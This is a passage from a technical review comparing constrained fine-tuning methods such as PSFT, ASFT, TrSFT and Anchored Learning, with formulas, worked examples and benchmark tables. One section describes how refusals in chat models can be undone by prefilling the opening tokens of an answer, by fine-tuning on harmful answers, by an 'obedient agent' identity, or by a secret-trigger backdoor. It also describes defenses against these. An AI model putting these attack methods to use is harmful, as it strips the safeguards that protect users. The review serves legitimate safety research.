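A low learning rate doesn't always do so well. On IFEval it barely improved the Qwen model. On iGSM it brought Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only to 0.648, while Anchored Learning reached 0.994 with a slightly higher general score (0.441 against 0.424). When the Llama model was trained on IFEval, the low rate did better, scoring 0.642 against 0.600 for Anchored Learning, though the anchored model kept more of its general abilities. Wang and colleagues publish results for only one lower rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, and a rate between that and the 1 × 10⁻⁵ of their main SFT runs might have worked better for the Llama model on iGSM. Anchored Learning seems more dependable, but we can't tell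 from this comparison how much of its advantage a tuned learning rate would remove.

Wang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the three tasks in sequence. After the last task, the anchored model scored 0.700 on iGSM, the first task, and 0.297 on MedCalc, while low-rate SFT scored 0.330 and 0.157. They write that the anchored model was ahead on general tests too, but its general score was slightly lower, at 0.518 against 0.523. In this experiment, the method protected recently learned skills better than low-rate SFT did, but not older, general ones.

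The settings also affect how much the model learns and forgets. On MedCalc, the model learned more of the target task with the probability rule than with the logit rule, but it also forgot more. Target accuracy levelled off quickly as the number of rounds rose, but the general score went up and down as the numbers of rounds and passes per round changed. A developer who watched only the target task could therefore choose a schedule that needlessly harms older abilities. Choosing a better one requires tests of those abilities, even though the method needs none of the older training data.

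### A cap on the weight of improbable tokens

Trust-Region SFT (TrSFT) leaves the target alone and changes only the weight. As the section on clipping described, *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* replaces SFT's multiplier 1/p with 1/max(p, α). Here α is a probability threshold, with no connection to the mixing coefficient above. The corresponding loss is the usual −log p when p is at least α, and below that it continues as a straight line:

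loss = 1 − log α − p/α

When the target token's probability p is 0, the ordinary loss is infinite, while the TrSFT loss is about 3.3 for α = 0.1. Setting α = 0 gives plain SFT, and α = 1 gives the gradient of DFT. For values of α in between, TrSFT pushes up the target token's logit as strongly as SFT does when p is at least α, and 1/α times as strongly as DFT does when p is below α.

The next table adds TrSFT to the earlier rough calculation of how long a target token takes to reach a probability of 0.5.

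| Starting probability | SFT | TrSFT, α = 0.1 | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 13 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 103 | 1,013 |

Under TrSFT, a token with a starting probability of 0.01 takes a little over twice as long to learn as under SFT, which is tolerable. At 0.001 it takes thirteen times as long, so TrSFT should still be slow to teach facts to which the model assigns very low probability.

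Despite its name, the method has no trust region in TRPO's sense, because it only checks whether the current model gives the token a reasonable probability. A token that passes α gets the full SFT gradient, and the method doesn't limit how far the model can move over a run.

The paper motivates the cap with a toy experiment. The expert distribution, which stands for the source of the example answers, has three separate peaks, and the model being trained has only two. Under the ordinary SFT loss, the model put some probability in the gaps between peaks early in training, where neither the expert nor the original model had put any. Long training mostly corrected this. With the cap, the model first fitted the peaks it already overlapped with and avoided the gaps. The paper argues that probability in such gaps would appear as repetition and garbled text in a language model.

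The toy model probably exaggerates the effect. Its peaks are Gaussian, and an example pulls harder on a Gaussian's centre the farther away it is. In a language model's softmax, the SFT gradient on a logit at a single position never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The toy model also has too few peaks to match the expert, while a softmax can represent any distribution over the vocabulary. The analogy still partly holds, because a language model can run short of capacity across many contexts at once.

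### What the cap removes from the expert's distribution

According to a proposition in the paper, when the expert uses several tokens at one position, the best distribution under the capped loss drops every token whose expert probability is below αλ and divides the remaining probabilities by λ. Here λ is the total expert probability of the tokens that remain.

Suppose the expert uses three tokens with probabilities 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06, and α = 0.1. The third token falls below the threshold of 0.094, so TrSFT gives it zero probability and raises the other two to 0.64 and 0.36. SFT would reproduce all three probabilities, and DFT would put all the probability on the first token. In the earlier example, with a 60 to 40 split between two words, TrSFT at α = 0.1 keeps the split exactly. It therefore avoids DFT's collapse for any continuation the expert uses reasonably often.

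The proof that a suitable λ always exists has a small gap. It leaves out the borderline case, in which a token sits exactly on the threshold, on the grounds that this is too rare to matter. But λ depends on which tokens remain, and it can take a value that puts a token exactly on the threshold. With two tokens at 0.905 and 0.095, dropping the second lowers the threshold to 0.0905, so the token should be kept, but keeping it raises the threshold to 0.1, so it should be dropped. The second token's optimal probability, calculated directly, is about 0.047, so the loss roughly halves the token's probability instead of removing the token. With two tokens, this happens only when the rarer one is between about 0.091 and 0.1, and the conclusion that the cap removes rare tokens still holds.

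The paper presents this pruning as a benefit because it concentrates the model on the expert's main habits. It is a drawback for a developer who wants the rare continuations, such as an unusual but correct method of proof. In most fine-tuning data, however, a given context appears only once, so the target has an expert probability of 1 at that position and the capped loss has the same optimum as SFT. The cap then only changes how quickly the model reaches that optimum.

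### Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning

TrSFT is one part of TRAPO, a method that combines imitation with RL on each training problem. The model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, the first four without help. If its average score so far is low, the later attempts start from part or all of a solution by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The fifth and sixth attempts get the first 20 per cent of the solution, the seventh gets half and the eighth gets all of it. The RL loss applies to the text the model writes, and an imitation loss applies to the text from DeepSeek-R1.

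The choice of imitation loss turned out to matter a great deal. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 50.4 |
| with expert openings, no imitation loss | 52.7 |
| with expert openings and plain SFT loss | 32.3 |
| with expert openings and the LUFFY loss | 53.6 |
| with expert openings and TrSFT | 56.6 |

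LUFFY, another hybrid method, treats expert solutions as off-policy RL data. Adding the plain SFT loss gave a score 18.1 points below GRPO alone and 20.4 below the same set-up without any imitation loss. SFT by itself scored 50.3 on the same kind of expert solutions, so imitation was harmful in combination with RL but not in general. The paper's explanation is that SFT recovers from its disordered early phase if it has time, but in TRAPO the model has to write its own answers during that phase, so the RL updates are based on degenerate text.

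That explanation is plausible, but the ablation doesn't rule out a simpler one. The cap also shrinks the whole imitation gradient relative to the RL gradient. A plain SFT loss with a small coefficient would do the same, but the ablation didn't test one. Among the values of α it tested, from 0 to 1, 0.1 gave the best accuracy. Since α = 1 has DFT's gradient, this suggests that full DFT weighting limits the update too much for this purpose.

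The paper tests TrSFT only inside this mixture, so we don't know how well a model would learn a new skill or preserve old ones in ordinary fine-tuning with TrSFT, without an RL loss. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' result that SFT nearly matched DFT on mathematics when it skipped tokens with a probability below 0.2. TrSFT applies a gentler version of the same rule, so it might do about as well on mathematics.

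### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which predates PSFT and ASFT, traces this weakness to the opening words of an answer. Its lead author is not the Qi whose work on total variation appeared in the section on clipping.

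Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues gave the same requests to the base model, which has had no safety training, and 68.6 per cent of its answers were harmful. The share fell to 2.1 per cent when they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the base model complete it. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of an answer.

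Two other measurements support this reading. The KL divergence between the safety-trained model and its base on harmful answers is much higher at the first few tokens than later. When the attacker supplies the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continues it harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases.

Fine-tuning can exploit the same weakness. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. Before this training, the model gave very low probability to the opening tokens of the training answers, so those tokens had the largest loss and gradients, and the model's distribution changed most at their positions.

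### A soft limit that depends on position

If the first few tokens carry most of the safety training, a fine-tuning loss could protect them in particular. For each target token, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the frozen safety-trained model. Qi and colleagues use the loss

loss = −(2/β) log σ(β log r)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function and β is a constant that can differ by position. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight, which simplifies to

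weight = 2/(1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1 and the weight is 1, so the first step is plain SFT. The weight shrinks as a target token gains probability and rises, up to 2, if the token loses probability. A larger β makes the weight fall sooner. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest of the answer.

| Ratio r | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
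| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

The rule resembles PSFT's clip with the old policy fixed at the starting model, except that the gradient fades and never reaches zero. When β is large, improbable tokens are still learned much more slowly than under plain SFT. By the same rough calculation as before, a token whose probability stays well below 1 takes 4.6 units of time to become a hundred times more probable under SFT, compared with 5.2 under this rule at β = 0.1, 11 at β = 0.5 and about 2,500 at β = 2.

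This is why the limit can block an attack without blocking most ordinary learning. The safety-trained model gives the opening tokens of a harmful answer very low probability, so they can become common only if r rises a lot. If the model already gives each opening token of a harmless answer a probability of, say, 0.3, r can't exceed 3.3, and at β = 2 the weight stays above 0.16. From the sixth token on, the loss is close to plain SFT.

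Like PSFT's clip, the weight does not account for shifts of probability among non-target tokens. It needs only one probability from the reference model at each position. Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from the KL-regularised RL objective, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty at each position.

### Results under harmful and harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in six ways and then measured how often it answered harmful requests harmfully.

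| Fine-tuning data | Before | SFT | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| "obedient agent" identity | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| harmful answers after a secret trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 |
| dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

All figures are percentages, and in the third row the requests include the trigger. The effect is large and consistent across the attacks. On Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, another chat model, the constraint reduced the harmful rate after the first attack from 81.6 to 1.9 per cent. Plain SFT on the harmless datasets barely affected Gemma's refusals, so there was little damage for the constraint to prevent.

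The constraint reduced learning only slightly in most cases. On dialogue summaries, the Llama model scored 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 without it, and on database queries it scored 98.5 and 99.1. The drop was larger on GSM8K, from 41.7 to 37.4. The model had started at 25.5, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain. It did not lower Gemma's GSM8K score.

The results support both the diagnosis and the remedy, because a strong limit on five tokens could hardly have worked if refusals depended equally on the whole answer. But the limit is weak after the fifth token (β = 0.1), so training on harmful answers can change the rest almost freely. The constrained model may therefore have become more capable of continuing a harmful answer, even though it rarely starts one. The main results don't include the harder test of an attacker who can both fine-tune the model and write the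 opening of its answers. Qi and colleagues say that the method may not be a perfect defence and that attackers may adapt to it.

They also tried to teach the chat model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They trained it on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with the model's own original answers to harmless requests. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 2.8 per cent of cases, down from 42.1 per cent before this training. It was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

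Later work suggests that training can make refusals depend on more than the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with standard Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It measures how strongly each version suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression over three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged schedule. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of an answer. If a model's refusals depend on later tokens too, a limit on the first five would protect a smaller part of them, and β might have to stay high past the fifth token, which would restrict learning more. The paper doesn't test fine-tuning limits, so this is a guess.

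### Protection before fine-tuning starts

A constrained loss protects refusals only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses it. A company that fine-tunes its own model on customers' data can require it, but anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can run plain SFT. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, raise this objection to every method that acts during fine-tuning, and propose preparing the model before fine-tuning instead.

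Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), modifies the RL stage in which a model learns to be safe. Instead of the model's own average reward, FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a set KL divergence of it, on the assumption that later fine-tuning will end somewhere in that neighbourhood. The worst such model has a known form, so the problem reduces to maximising, for each prompt,

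−λ log( average of exp(−reward/λ) )

where a smaller λ gives more weight to the lowest rewards. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 in 95 per cent of its answers and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.8. The average favours the first, 0.95 to 0.8. At λ = 0.1 the robust objective gives it only 0.30 and leaves the second at 0.8. Occasional bad answers count heavily because fine-tuning can make them common without moving the model far in KL.

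Sabbaghi and colleagues checked the assumption by training several models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuning them on GSM8K at a range of learning rates. Safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and larger models lost less. In most runs the divergence stayed within 0.3 nats per token, and around that point the answers' helpfulness also dropped sharply. They report that FRPO substantially reduced how much safety the models lost in later fine-tuning, with both SFT and RL. In a separate test on mathematics, a model trained with FRPO and then fine-tuned on programming kept 22 per cent higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than one trained with GRPO.

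Someone who wants a useful model and stops before overfitting will probably stay within the neighbourhood. An attacker is less likely to, because one who only wants harmful answers may accept a larger KL divergence and some loss of quality elsewhere.

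## Slowing the path or changing the destination: one example worked through

Some constraints make each training step smaller but leave the loss lowest at the same distribution as before, so with enough training the model ends up where plain SFT would have taken it. Others change which distribution has the lowest loss, and longer training moves the model toward that distribution instead. The literature uses the phrase "trust region" for both kinds, but they give very different results when a developer trains for longer than planned.

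An example small enough to solve by hand shows which methods only slow training and which change the model it ends with. Suppose that only three tokens, A, B and C, can follow a certain text. In the training data they follow it with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Assume that the model can represent any distribution over the three tokens and that training continues until the loss stops falling. The example is not from the papers, but the figures below follow from their loss functions.

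| Method | A | B | C | KL(base‖end point) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.03 |
| SFT | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| PSFT, copy refreshed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Anchored Learning, many rounds | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| SFT with KL(base‖model), λ = 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| DFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
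| ASFT, λ = 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| TrSFT, α = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | infinite | 0.64 |
| PSFT, copy never refreshed, ε = 0.28 | 0.256 | 0.384 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.08 |

### Three methods that end at the data frequencies

The average SFT loss is −Σ data(i) log p(i), where data(i) is token i's frequency in the data and p(i) is its probability under the model. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the loss is lowest when data(i)/p(i) is the same for every token, which means p(i) = data(i).

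Each time PSFT refreshes its copy of the model, the gradient is at first the same as the SFT gradient, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the data frequencies. A model that has reached those frequencies therefore stays there.

Getting there requires taking only a few small steps between refreshes. In that interval, PSFT maximises the average of min(r, 1.28), and the table shows what would happen if training fully maximised this average each time.

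| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.384 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.492 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.419 | 0.581 | 0 |

By the third round C has disappeared, although it makes up a tenth of the data. Within a round, the objective weights each token by its data frequency divided by its old probability, and training keeps raising the probabilities of the tokens with the largest weights until they reach the clip. Only refreshing the old copy corrects this. The main experiments of Zhu and colleagues take eight small steps per copy, so the model should move little between refreshes, and the data frequencies are then a fair approximation of where training ends.

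Under exact matching, Anchored Learning converges to its frozen SFT model, whose probabilities equal the data frequencies if SFT has fully converged. After the default five rounds, the model being trained would be at about (0.59, 0.30, 0.11).

Wang and colleagues contrast this with a static penalty, which they write as

(1 − β) · KL(model‖SFT) + β · KL(model‖base)

Its minimum is a fixed compromise between the two models, a geometric mean with weight β on the base model. The paper proves that this compromise never equals the SFT model unless β is zero, whereas Anchored Learning's moving target converges to the SFT model. But under the default logit rule, if the model matches its target exactly in every round, t rounds lead to the same geometric mean with β = (1 − α)^t. So under the paper's own assumptions, any finite run of Anchored Learning also ends at a fixed compromise, and it reaches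 the SFT model only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

### Methods that change the end point

With a KL(base‖model) penalty, ordinary SFT ends at the weighted average described earlier, between the data and the base model. At λ = 0.05 this gives A a probability of (0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2)/1.05 = 0.58. Without the penalty it would be 0.6, so for this context the light penalty barely changes the end point.

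DFT follows the gradient of −Σ data(i) p(i), so it puts all the probability on the most frequent token, as in the earlier example with two competing words.

ASFT adds λ · KL(base‖model) to the DFT loss. Setting the derivatives to zero, with a multiplier μ to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

p(i) = λ · base(i) / (μ − data(i))

With λ = 0.05, the numerators are 0.010, 0.015 and 0.025, and the three probabilities sum to 1 when μ is about 0.6111. The denominators are then roughly 0.011, 0.311 and 0.511, so the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A gets most of the probability because μ is only slightly above its data frequency. B and C are almost equal, though B is three times as common in the data, because C's higher starting probability makes up for its lower frequency.

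With KL(model‖base) at the same weight, A would end at 0.996.

TrSFT, the capped loss from *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization*, drops the rarest tokens. At α = 0.2, if A and B are kept, their total frequency is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. C falls below the threshold, so A and B share its probability in proportion to their frequencies.

This result depends heavily on α. At 0.1, the value in the paper's main experiments, C lies exactly on the threshold, and solving the problem directly gives the data frequencies. C vanishes once α reaches about 0.11. From 0.5 upwards, B vanishes too, and TrSFT ends at the same point as DFT.

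The last row of the table shows PSFT with its copy frozen at the starting model. Training then maximises Σ data(i) · min(p(i)/base(i), 1.28). Each unit of probability adds 0.6/0.2 = 3 to this sum if assigned to A, 1 if assigned to B and 0.2 if assigned to C. A therefore rises first, to its limit of 0.256, followed by B, to its limit of 0.384. C receives the remaining 0.36. B ends too high, even though its probability was correct in the starting model, because A reaches its limit before it can absorb all the probability removed from C.

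The soft limit that Qi, Panda and colleagues designed to protect refusals also measures change from a fixed model. At the strong setting, β = 2, training ends at about (0.39, 0.37, 0.25). At the weak setting, β = 0.1, which they use from the sixth token on, it ends at (0.58, 0.31, 0.11), close to the result of plain SFT.

### What follows for longer training

If the example is a fair guide, a refreshed clip protects the model only if training stops early enough. At ε = 0.28, the clip lets A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 within five refresh intervals, which is less than 3 per cent of an epoch on the mathematics data of Zhu and colleagues. After that, mainly the low learning rate keeps the model from reaching its destination.

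Zhu and colleagues tested longer training directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PSFT for five epochs and for ten on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the win rate rose from 11.4 per cent after five epochs to 17.4 after ten. SFT had reached 17.9 in five epochs at a learning rate twenty times higher. With longer training, PSFT therefore nearly matched SFT on the target behaviour, as in the example. Zhu and colleagues report that the longer run kept general abilities relatively well, despite some degradation that they attribute to possible overfitting. PSFT still did better than SFT on these older abilities, either because ten epochs were too few to bring it down to SFT's level or because the slower path led to a better model.

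The light anchor in ASFT prevents total collapse, since no token that the base model uses can fall to zero. The model still becomes far more concentrated than the data, with a probability of 0.90 on A where the data has 0.60. Measured by KL(base‖model), ASFT ends more than twice as far from the starting model as plain SFT does, at 1.41 against 0.58. Although the anchor is meant to limit drift, it limits the drift that DFT would cause, which is unbounded, so ASFT can drift much less than DFT and still drift more than SFT.

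In the example, the anchor weight λ must reach about 0.16 for ASFT to end no further from the base model than SFT, and about 0.24 for A to come down to 0.60. Even then, B is at 0.19 and C is at 0.21, twice its frequency in the data. No value of λ reproduces all three frequencies. The KL penalty on ordinary SFT is therefore the better choice, at least for a developer who wants the model to reflect how often each continuation occurs.

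A fixed hard limit keeps the model near its start and blocks most of the learning. Zhu and colleagues ran this variant on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Old policy | AIME-24 | AIME-25 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.25 | 8.75 | 73.94 |
| Never refreshed | 13.02 | 11.15 | 76.46 |
| Refreshed every 8 steps | 19.38 | 21.98 | 73.03 |

With the copy frozen, the model made less than a quarter of the gain on AIME-24 and less than a fifth of the gain on AIME-25. Its instruction-following did not get worse. Zhu and colleagues say the gains were smaller because a region centred on the initial model limits how much the model can learn from the data, which is also what the example suggests. The model could still make small gains because the clip never applies to tokens whose initial probability is above 0.78.

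### Why real runs may end elsewhere

The example covers only one context, but a language model uses the same parameters for every context, and most of the abilities that fine-tuning damages involve text outside its training data. Two models can give A, B and C identical probabilities and still differ in how well they write programs. The damage to other abilities may therefore depend more on the path training takes than on the final probabilities of A, B and C.

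Changing the learning rate does not change the SFT loss, so in the example it would not change the end point either. But in the iGSM runs of Wang and colleagues, a lower rate preserved most of the general ability that SFT otherwise destroyed, with slightly lower target accuracy. They give shared parameters and the non-convex loss as reasons SFT overwrites earlier learning. A non-convex loss can have many low points, and small steps may reach a different one from large steps.

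Their KL baseline is harder to explain with the example. The model learned far less than with plain SFT and gained only slight protection. The baseline penalises KL(model‖base) with a coefficient of 0.2, which gives a three-token end point of about (0.53, 0.32, 0.15). That is close to the data, so one would expect the model to learn nearly everything and gain little protection. In the example, the task loss and the penalty balance at each context separately. When all contexts share parameters, a change that helps one context may raise the penalty at many others, and a finite run may never reach the balance.

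Finite data also makes the differences in the table less clear, because in most fine-tuning sets a given context occurs once, with a single target. If A were the only target, SFT, DFT, TrSFT and refreshed PSFT would all end with A at 1, and so would Anchored Learning after many rounds. SFT with the KL penalty and ASFT would both end with A at 0.96 if λ = 0.05. In such data, the split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 describes many similar contexts that the model doesn't yet distinguish. As the model memorises individual examples, even plain SFT concentrates its probability, and the methods become harder to tell apart on the training text.

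Most runs stop well before reaching these endpoints. Suppose training adjusts the three logits directly in very small steps. DFT then passes through about (0.60, 0.23, 0.17) on its way to (1, 0, 0). Stopping at the first point would give a model that produces A at the right frequency and has a KL(base‖model) of only 0.40, less than that of fully trained SFT. DFT can therefore look conservative in a short run, even though it has the worst endpoint.

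Published DFT runs differ a lot in length. With 10,000 examples, the mathematics runs in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* made one pass in batches of 256, or about 39 updates, while the medical runs made about 470. Both used a cosine learning-rate schedule, so the steps shrink at the end whether or not the model has converged. The shorter runs may partly explain why DFT did so much better on mathematics, but they can't fully explain it, because DFT's medical scores rose when the data, and with it the number of updates, grew tenfold.

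The Adam optimiser also affects how much a method slows training. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so scaling down all gradients by the same factor hardly slows training. A method that scales down only some tokens' gradients reduces those tokens' relative influence, but it may not shorten the overall step as much as its formula suggests. Zhu and colleagues also applied weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, in both SFT and PSFT. Strictly speaking, this alone shifts both methods' end points away from the data frequencies.

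## Target skill gained and earlier abilities kept: what the experiments show

A constrained method is worth using only if it teaches the new skill about as well as plain SFT and leaves more of the model's earlier abilities intact. The evidence on earlier abilities is much better for PSFT than for ASFT, because Zhu and colleagues tested their PSFT models on the subject of the training data and on several others, while the main ASFT experiments covered only the subject each model was trained on.

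### PSFT on long mathematical reasoning

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on OpenR1-Math, a collection of long worked solutions. They measured the target skill with six mathematics tests, and other abilities with IFEval and six tests of science, general knowledge, health care and truthfulness. The table gives average scores. The last column is calculated from their scores on the individual tests.

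| Model and method | Mathematics | Other abilities | IFEval alone | Other abilities without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 37.98 | 59.85 | 73.94 | 57.50 |
| Qwen, SFT | 47.99 | 57.90 | 54.42 | 58.48 |
| Qwen, PSFT | 46.98 | 61.26 | 73.03 | 59.29 |
| Qwen, PSFT with warm-up | 48.17 | 58.53 | 55.07 | 59.10 |
| Llama, before training | 20.11 | 52.70 | 78.10 | 48.46 |
| Llama, SFT | 36.80 | 50.49 | 33.45 | 53.33 |
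| Llama, PSFT | 35.93 | 59.25 | 69.75 | 57.50 |
| Llama, PSFT with warm-up | 38.36 | 53.48 | 33.08 | 56.88 |

On both Qwen and Llama, PSFT scored about one point lower than SFT in mathematics. It scored higher on other abilities, by 3.4 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama. IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, accounts for about 79 per cent of that lead for Qwen and 59 per cent for Llama.

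Outside IFEval, SFT caused little forgetting. It raised the average score on the other six tests for both models, probably because practicing long reasoning also helps with exam questions. The only scores that fell were Qwen's on TruthfulQA, from 66.10 to 63.14, and Llama's on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 24.62 to 19.38. PSFT's lead over SFT on these six tests, 0.8 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama, therefore comes mostly from larger improvements.

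The IFEval losses may also overstate how much the SFT models forgot. IFEval checks rules that a program can verify, such as a word limit. A model that has learned to reason at length may break such a rule even though it can still interpret it correctly, or it may run past the 4,096 tokens that Zhu and colleagues allowed for each answer. Llama's GPQA score after SFT was 19, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that some answers were missing or unreadable. Zhu and colleagues don't break down the failures by cause. Failure to follow instructions is a problem whatever the cause, but a change of style should be easier to repair than a lost ability.

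The optional SFT warm-up gave the best mathematics averages on both models but lost PSFT's protection on IFEval, as the section on clipping described. It kept nearly all of PSFT's lead on the other six tests. PSFT therefore seems to have two separate benefits. It avoids damage to instruction-following only when used from the start of training, but it improves results on exam questions even after an SFT warm-up.

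### PSFT on other models and data

The vision-language experiment gives better evidence of retention because it doesn't depend on IFEval. Good reasoning examples with images are scarce, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on text-only mathematics. They updated the language part of the model and left the visual part fixed.

| Test | Before | SFT | PSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in text (six tests) | 28.14 | 34.08 | 33.95 |
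| Mathematics with images (three tests) | 44.37 | 46.87 | 47.15 |
| MMLU | 63.10 | 45.39 | 62.44 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.90 | 40.67 | 50.55 |
| MMMU | 41.89 | 40.78 | 43.33 |
| MMMU-Pro | 29.59 | 23.58 | 27.63 |

SFT and PSFT taught mathematics equally well, but SFT lowered the MMLU score by nearly 18 points and PSFT by less than one. PSFT did lower the score by two points on MMMU-Pro, the harder version of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions about images in many subjects.

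Zhu and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its network for each token. PSFT beat SFT by 61.67 to 59.89 on AIME-24 and by 88.52 to 50.56 on IFEval. The paper gives no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether either method improved its mathematics. Zhu and colleagues report that, with programming data, both methods learned the task and PSFT better preserved the ability to follow instructions in mathematics. After training on chatbot answers from UltraFeedback, the methods scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval, another test scored by a judge model, with length-corrected win rates of 12.24 per cent for SFT and 11.79 per cent for PSFT.

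DFT did badly on the long mathematical solutions. It left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 10.73 on AIME-24, slightly below its starting score of 11.25, and cut its IFEval score from 73.94 to 47.34. The importance-weighted method iw-SFT reached 17.64 on AIME-24, with an IFEval score of 43.92. DFT's failure is surprising because it usually does best on mathematics. The reason may be that the long solutions often reconsider earlier steps, a style this model was probably unlikely to produce, and DFT gives improbable tokens little weight. That would explain the lack of progress in mathematics but not the loss of nearly 27 points on IFEval, which looks more like the drift in the medical experiments.

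### ASFT on medicine, mathematics and code

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports its main results for LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The medical average covers MedMCQA, MedQA (questions in the style of medical licensing exams) and the medical part of MMLU. The mathematics average covers five tests, with 16 sampled answers per problem. Before training, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.38 on medicine and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12.61 on mathematics.

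| Training examples | Medicine, SFT | Medicine, DFT | Medicine, ASFT | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, DFT | Mathematics, ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 29.19 | 42.03 | 16.73 | 27.37 | 28.75 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 33.14 | 42.01 | 19.13 | 27.66 | 27.58 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 38.06 | 39.98 | 19.15 | 26.84 | 30.50 |

Four of the mathematics averages here are recalculated from the scores on the individual tests, because the printed averages don't match those scores. The recalculation reduces DFT's lead over ASFT at 30,000 examples from 0.48 points to 0.08, and ASFT's lead over DFT at 100,000 examples from 4.46 points to 3.66. The paper's introduction gives the second lead as 4.85 points. About half of the 3.66-point lead comes from one test, AMC 2023.

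In mathematics, most of the gain over SFT comes from the DFT weighting, and the anchor adds zero to four points. The anchor matters far more in medicine. With 10,000 examples, ASFT scored 12.8 points above DFT and 8.7 above SFT, and came within a quarter of a point of the RL algorithm DAPO.

ASFT's medical score fell by two points as the training set grew tenfold, while DFT's rose by nearly nine. It seems more likely that a small amount of ASFT training taught LLaMA-2-7B to use medical knowledge it already had than that it taught the model new facts, since more examples should have helped it learn facts. The anchor then seems to have kept further training from undoing the gain. This explanation would fit the earlier calculation that ASFT learns improbable tokens at least as slowly as DFT, but the table isn't enough to confirm it.

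ASFT had a small advantage over SFT on programming. After training on 10,000 coding examples, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 27.0 with ASFT, 26.4 with SFT, 25.7 with iw-SFT and 19.8 with DFT, compared with 20.3 before training. ASFT scored higher than SFT on HumanEval and its extended version but lower on MBPP and MBPP+.

The paper also repeated the medical experiment with 10,000 examples on other models.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
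|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 53.30 | 41.56 | 42.00 | 55.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.27 | 60.02 | 45.67 | 65.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.50 | 68.14 | 55.99 | 69.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.92 | 33.84 | 71.58 | 78.59 |

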